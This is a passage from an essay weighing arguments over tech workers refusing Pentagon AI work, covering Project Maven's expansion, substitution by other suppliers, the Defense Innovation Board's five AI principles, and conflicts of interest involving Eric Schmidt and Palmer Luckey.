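The 2024 contract paid for thousands of users of the Maven system at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By March 2026 every combatant command had the system, and the deputy defense secretary had made it a "program of record" in a memo seen by Bloomberg Government (*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). That status gives it a regular place in the budget. The system grew from about 20,000 users in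 May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). For 2027 the Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for the system and a related network.

American forces used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran in 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. But Manson told Hendrix that the pace was not necessarily due to AI, though the military itself says that AI tools have cut some tasks from days or hours to seconds. The number of targets struck also does not show whether a war is going well, and Iran is a much weaker opponent than China. Still, this record makes it hard to argue that Google's workers left the Pentagon without AI for targeting.

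The record also supports the workers' prediction about what Maven would become. In 2019 Shanahan insisted that it was not "a weapons project". General Chris Donahue, who used it to help Ukraine find Russian targets, later agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system. Manson also found that the team had wanted from early on to put AI on the drones themselves. Campaigners had feared this, and the Pentagon had not made it public.

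### Substitution

If another supplier quickly does the work a company refuses, and does it equally well, both sides of this dispute have a weaker case. The United States loses little, so Luckey's argument fails. But the refusal also prevents little harm, and the man at the San Francisco forum was wrong to say that if they didn't build it, no one would. If the replacement is slower or worse, the country loses some capability, and any harm done with that capability also comes later or on a smaller scale.

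Critics cannot consistently say that refusing a contract is pointless and that refusing the same contract endangers the country. Workers face the same problem if they say both that they kept AI out of war and that the Pentagon lost nothing. The Maven record suggests that both effects were real but small.

Luckey could reply that he is worried about a whole industry refusing military work. In 2022 he said he had founded Anduril partly because the large technology companies had opted out of defense and start-ups were not filling the gap. But Anduril is an example of substitution, because he saw an opportunity when established companies stayed away, and investors funded the company.

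Anthropic's refusal in 2026 was harder to work around, even with other companies ready to sign, because Claude had supplied all the language-model features of the Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that he could not easily switch on other models inside classified systems. But Anthropic had offered to keep supplying Claude if the Pentagon accepted two limits on its use, and the Pentagon chose to remove Claude instead.

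By the same reasoning, a refusal at Palantir would now matter far more than Google's did. In its 2023 notice, the Pentagon named Palantir as the only suitable supplier of the Maven Smart System. In August 2026 it awarded the company up to $244 million more in work without competition (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*). If Palantir's engineers stopped work, it is hard to see who could replace them quickly.

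### What else holds the Pentagon back

America would lose its lead through refusal only if many capable people refused, and the evidence on how many would is poor. Captain Sean Heritage, who helped run the Pentagon's outreach office for technology companies, said in June 2018 that the objectors in the news were few and that many people were willing to work with the military. He had an interest in saying so, but even at Google only a small minority signed the Maven letter. Signatures are a poor measure of how many would refuse, though, because some people object without signing and others sign but would not quit.

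Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) reported Work's attack on Google but added that the main barrier to defense work was bureaucracy, not ethics. Most companies saw the Pentagon as a small, low-margin customer with complicated rules. The founder of Govini, a data company whose board Work had joined, said that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with the Pentagon.

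More recent accounts describe similar trouble. CSIS cites an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding its effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons, and that the services were duplicating each other's work. Manson told Bateman that AI target recognition had not succeeded on American drones. She blamed algorithms that arrived late, the difficulty of fitting them to many kinds of drone, infighting, and companies that preferred their own software to Maven's; she did not list conscientious objection as a cause.

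There is no obvious shortage of money either. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Kraus. Luckey himself now blames several things. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he criticised Pentagon bureaucracy, America's shrunken industrial base and what he calls the "national divorce" between technology and national security.

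Even so, America may not be safely ahead. Manson reports that American officials privately told a British counterpart they were "not ready" for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The quality of China's military AI is much harder to establish from public evidence. Kania thought in 2019 that the Communist Party's control over companies might stifle the innovation it was meant to exploit. But if the United States does fall behind, petitions at Google are unlikely to be a major reason.

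### The workers' replies

In October 2018 a group of Microsoft employees anonymously urged the company not to bid for JEDI, a $10 billion military cloud contract. They anticipated the objection that another company would take the work if Microsoft did not. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* quotes their reply that "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position" and that workers at the other company should refuse too.

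This is a sound moral point, because wrong work does not become right when someone else is willing to do it. It is also a reply to critics who call refusal pointless, since people may decline to take part in something they cannot stop. But it does not show that the work is wrong, and someone who thinks Taiwan's survival may depend on American drones will not accept that it is.

The appeal to workers elsewhere is a practical plan to stop others from taking on work that one company refuses, but it has not worked so far. The Microsoft employees' letter against bidding on JEDI appeared hours after bids were due, and Microsoft bid anyway, according to FedScoop's *‘Don’t bid on JEDI,’ employees tell Microsoft*. The joint letter from Google and OpenAI employees in 2026 came closer to what the Microsoft workers wanted, but both companies signed with the Pentagon.

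If the workers persuaded more American companies, the Pentagon would have fewer substitutes and Luckey's argument would become stronger. To answer him fully, the workers' appeal would have to reach engineers in China, and neither the workers nor their critics have shown whether those engineers could refuse. If they cannot, coordinated refusal would restrain only the United States. Some Chinese engineers may quietly choose to work on games or shopping apps instead, but signing an open letter telling a Chinese company to drop a military contract would be much riskier, given the state's power over employers.

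An international agreement could restrain both. In a 2018 pledge, more than 100 engineering students at Stanford and other universities promised to support a global ban on autonomous weapons. But Kraus notes that over a decade of effort at the United Nations has not produced even an agreed definition of autonomy.

William Hartung, who studies the arms industry, questions whether the race can be won. In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy—They're Bloodthirsty*, Hartung (2025) attacks Karp's later call for a new Manhattan Project that would give America and its allies "exclusive control" of the most advanced battlefield AI. He writes that some Americans believed after 1945 that they could keep their nuclear advantage permanently, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons. China has the money and talent to compete in AI. He adds that the Pentagon has a long history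 of disappointment with supposed miracle weapons, from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam to Reagan's missile shield.

Hartung argues persuasively that no country can keep exclusive control of new weapons for long. If no lead lasts, each side's advances mostly give the other a reason to hurry, and the engineers who join in add to that pressure. But Karp's argument from deterrence does not need a permanent lead, because a country may build weapons it knows its rival will copy rather than face that rival without them. Hartung would rather have the best technical minds work on clean energy and preventing pandemics, but that work would not help Taiwan if China invaded.

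## Schmidt on writing the rules from inside

Karp and Luckey want companies to leave the limits on military technology to the government, while Schmidt gives companies a larger role. He thinks the armed forces need commercial AI, and he expects industry to agree on how the military may use it. His view implies that Google's protesters should stay in their jobs, because people who leave cannot help shape that agreement, though he did not tell them this himself.

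Schmidt made this case mostly in testimony and committee work between 2018 and 2022, before any company faced "any lawful purpose" terms. He was much gentler with the protesters than Karp or Luckey were.

### The hearing of April 2018

Schmidt testified to the House Armed Services Committee on 17 April 2018, while people were still signing the Maven letter. In his written evidence, *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018), he argued that private companies now develop the technologies that give modern weapons their greatest advantage. When the Pentagon led the world in nuclear weapons and stealth, it could set its own pace. But it has to buy software that others invent, and its rivals can buy the same software, so the advantage goes to whoever adopts it fastest.

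Schmidt expected AI to spread throughout the Pentagon, from personnel and logistics to purchasing and combat operations, and he compared its importance to that of nuclear weapons. He called Maven the Pentagon's most successful attempt so far to use AI. The House Armed Services Committee's official transcript, *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), records him saying that AI would be useful for "defensive and perhaps offensive purposes as well". At the time, Google was telling its staff that Maven was for non-offensive uses only.

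Schmidt blamed the Pentagon's purchasing system for holding it back, because officials specify a product years before anyone delivers it. He described a sailor on a minesweeper who was beaming because the ship had just upgraded from Windows 95 to Windows XP, which dates from 2001. He said little about conscientious objectors. When the chairman asked whether technology companies were reluctant to work with the military, Schmidt replied that they were generally interested but that start-ups feared the cost of complying with its rules.

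Flatley and Bergen, in *Alphabet's Schmidt Says AI Good for Defense as Googlers Disagree*, presented Schmidt as an opponent of the protesters, though he declined to discuss them at the hearing. When Representative Elise Stefanik asked how the Pentagon could overcome the workers' scepticism about Maven, Schmidt said his two roles had kept him away from the details. He offered what he called speculation that the leading companies would reach "some kind of consensus" on which uses of AI were appropriate, and that the Pentagon would then work with those principles or against them.

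He also said a company should judge a military programme by its costs and benefits. That standard leaves plenty of room for refusal, since a company can count the loss of engineers against a programme. Google's executives could have defended leaving Maven on those grounds.

### Five principles for military AI

Schmidt already chaired a body that could propose rules. The Pentagon had launched the Defense Innovation Board in April 2016 to get advice from private-sector leaders, according to Defense Media Network. Its members included Jen Pahlka, the founder of the civic-technology group Code for America. By law, the board could only advise. Schmidt told the committee that the board had to hold public hearings and could not implement anything.

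Klare (2019) reports in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that Defense Secretary James Mattis asked the board for ethical principles in 2018. The request followed the revolt at Google, so workers who refused military work probably helped bring about the best example of writing rules from inside.

The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months on its *AI Principles*. It held two public sessions at universities and three round tables, and consulted more than 100 experts, including human rights lawyers, arms control activists and retired four-star generals. Members of the public submitted almost 200 pages of comments. The board tested its draft in a classified session against intelligence about how armies might use AI, and published the final version on 31 October 2019.

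| Principle | What the board asked of the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, and for the outcomes |
| Equitable | The Pentagon takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand how its systems work and can audit their data, design and methods |
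| Reliable | Each system has a well-defined domain of use, and the Pentagon tests it for that use throughout its life |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic control can shut down one that misbehaves |

The Pentagon adopted all five principles in February 2020 for both combat and office work, according to the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*. They are sensible engineering rules. A Google worker who feared that Maven's software would mistake a farmer for a fighter should want the Pentagon to follow the ones on reliability and traceability.

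But none of the board's five principles prohibits a particular use, whereas Google's own 2018 principles ruled out weapons. The board wrote that it had not designed its principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities". An autonomous weapon could satisfy all five if the Pentagon tested it well and considered the level of human judgment appropriate, so they offer very little to someone who objects to the weapon itself.

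The principles are Pentagon policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite, and they impose duties on the Pentagon but not on its suppliers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the principles affect Pentagon decisions in 2026. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that it cancelled or redesigned any system because of them, but this is weak evidence of failure, since a good internal review would catch problems before the public heard of them, and much of the work is classified.

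Hegseth's plans for autonomous weapons are a more worrying sign. In September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027. *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that he suggested testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the purpose was to cut out oversight by deploying untested weapons. The board wanted testing throughout a system's life, including before it is used against people. Battlefield tests alone would not meet that standard, even if Hegseth could argue that they are the most realistic.

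### China and the shortage of engineers

In November 2018 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee appointed Schmidt to the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and defense. At the time, he was still chairing the Defense Innovation Board and advising Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Schmidt became the commission's chair, and Robert Work, who had criticized Google over Maven, became vice chair. In March 2021 Schmidt, Work and colleagues presented the commission's final report to Congress in *Joint Written Testimony*.

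The commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It also concluded that a shortage of technical staff was the main obstacle to the government buying, building and using AI for national security. Its proposals included a reserve corps of technologists, modelled on the military reserves. According to Edwards (2022) in *AI National Security Commission Calls for DOD to Develop Career Pathways*, the commission's leaders later pressed the Pentagon to create proper career paths for AI specialists.

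These findings support Schmidt's view that the Pentagon needs outside engineers. But the remedy would also address one of the workers' complaints, because people who join a reserve corps know they are signing up to help the military. A Pentagon with more engineers of its own would have less need to win over people who joined Google to work on search.

Schmidt had made a similar case for working from inside in 2010, when Google was deciding whether to stop censoring its Chinese search engine. He wanted the company to stay in China and help the country become more open. He lost the argument, and Google moved the service to Hong Kong. By June 2022, he was telling The Wire China that the contest with China over technology platforms would be "the defining event of the rest of our lives". The magazine's article, *The Bridge Builder* (2022), suggests he was unlikely to still express his old hopes.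 Working from inside depends on a government's willingness to listen, and US officials have certainly listened to Schmidt more than Chinese officials were likely to listen to Google.

### The consensus of 2026

Eight years after Schmidt's prediction, the leading companies had reached a kind of consensus. Most had accepted "any lawful purpose" terms or something similar. Google's contract mentions mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the same two areas in which Anthropic had held out for binding limits. So the companies broadly agreed about where the dangers lie, but most of them let the Pentagon decide what to do about them.

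Schmidt had at least allowed that the Pentagon might work against the industry's principles. He could also say that the companies weakened themselves by negotiating separately. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace them.

This is probably true, but a joint position has force only if the companies are prepared to turn down the work together, so Schmidt's method depends on the threat of refusal. The Pentagon did accept the board's five principles without any such threat from the board, but those principles didn't rule out anything the Pentagon wanted to do.

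Individual employees have even less to bargain with. Alex Turner tried Schmidt's method at Google DeepMind and says he could not get the company to evaluate the limits he had drafted.

### Schmidt's two roles

Many people distrust all three critics because they stand to gain when the Pentagon buys more from technology companies. Schmidt's position was the most awkward, because in 2018 he was advising the Pentagon while sitting on Alphabet's board.

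Schmidt's defence was that he knew nothing about Google's military business. Defense One's *Eric Schmidt Didn’t Know That Google Was Working the Pentagon's AI Project* reports that Google and the Pentagon had agreed not to brief him about it and had his emails screened. He said he learned of the company's work on Maven from the press. He had heard the name of the JEDI cloud contract only the day before the hearing, when somebody mentioned it by accident.

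The rule controlled what Schmidt heard, but he already knew that Google sold cloud computing. His board had urged the Pentagon to get more computing power, and he told Congress that AI was impossible without modern commercial cloud services. Google was preparing a bid for JEDI at the time. The advice did not obviously favour Google, since officials thought that only Amazon could meet the security requirements. Still, by the day he praised Maven in a written submission to Congress, he presumably knew that Google was working on it.

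In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) raised a broader complaint in a letter to the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. The NSCAI had called for federal spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, while Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. His venture capital firm had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. It had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while he chaired the commission. Warren called this a clear conflict of interest and asked Austin whether Schmidt had received waivers from ethics rules.

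Warren relied on reporting by CNBC, Protocol and ProPublica, and she did not establish that Schmidt had broken a rule. The $950 million was a maximum, not the amount paid. One of the investments she listed, Beacon, makes software for freight shipping, which has little to do with weapons.

Schmidt's spokesperson said that he had complied fully with the rules, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio. People close to him added that he had disclosed his investments to the government in a private filing. EPIC, a privacy group, reports that the government withheld all 38 pages of this disclosure from the public. Schmidt may well have followed the rules, but readers of the commission's advice could not see what he stood to gain from it. He later disclosed more, and in a public form for a House hearing in May 2023, Schmidt (2023) listed Rebellion Defense among the companies that he directed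 or advised.

EPIC also found that a blog post from the Special Competitive Studies Project had dismissed protective AI regulation as "virtue signaling". Schmidt's charitable fund pays for the project, which is a private successor to the commission. The post may matter more than Schmidt's shares to anyone deciding whether to trust insiders to write the rules.

### Luckey and Project Meridian

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth named Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich as co-directors of Project Meridian, a study of the technology the US military will need in future wars. They have until 28 January 2027 to produce a public report with a classified annex. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Project Meridian* that they will also propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding the weapons they choose.

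In *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, McQue and Bowman (2026) pointed out that Luckey's Anduril and Musk's SpaceX could profit from the recommendations. Former defense officials and contracting experts told Turse they expected waste and runaway spending.

Luckey does not appear to have answered this criticism in public. Hegseth said the study was about the capabilities the military must master, not new strategies or policies. This does little to answer the criticism, because Anduril has more to gain from the choice of weapons than from a change of strategy. A better defence is that people who build weapons know what is possible, and that a public report will let Congress and Anduril's competitors check the advice.

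The appointment also seems inconsistent with Luckey's warning about a "corporatocracy", in which executives gain power over policy. He can reply that Hegseth invited him and is free to ignore his recommendations, but the Pentagon was equally free to reject Anthropic's contract terms and buy from someone else.

### Interests on both sides

Schmidt's financial interest is a good reason to check his arguments, but it does not refute them. His claim that the military depends on commercial AI is easy to check, and the Pentagon's reliance on Claude supports it. It is much harder to check whether $32 billion a year was the right amount to spend on research. Schmidt's investments matter more on that question because the public had to rely more on the commission's judgment.

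Karp had a commercial reason to welcome refusal at other companies, because Palantir gained from Google's exit from Maven. He criticized such refusal anyway, although doing so may have pleased his customers and helped him recruit engineers who like working for the military.

Karp and Luckey have both accused companies that turn down military work of having commercial motives, so they have little basis for objecting when people raise their own interests.

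The workers have interests too. Some want to protect their reputations or avoid awkward questions from friends. The ethics board that Google employees asked for in 2026 would have given them more power over the company, and organisers want more members. But people who resign give up a good salary, and those who sign letters under their own names may lose their jobs. Their willingness to do so is strong evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong about what their refusal will achieve.
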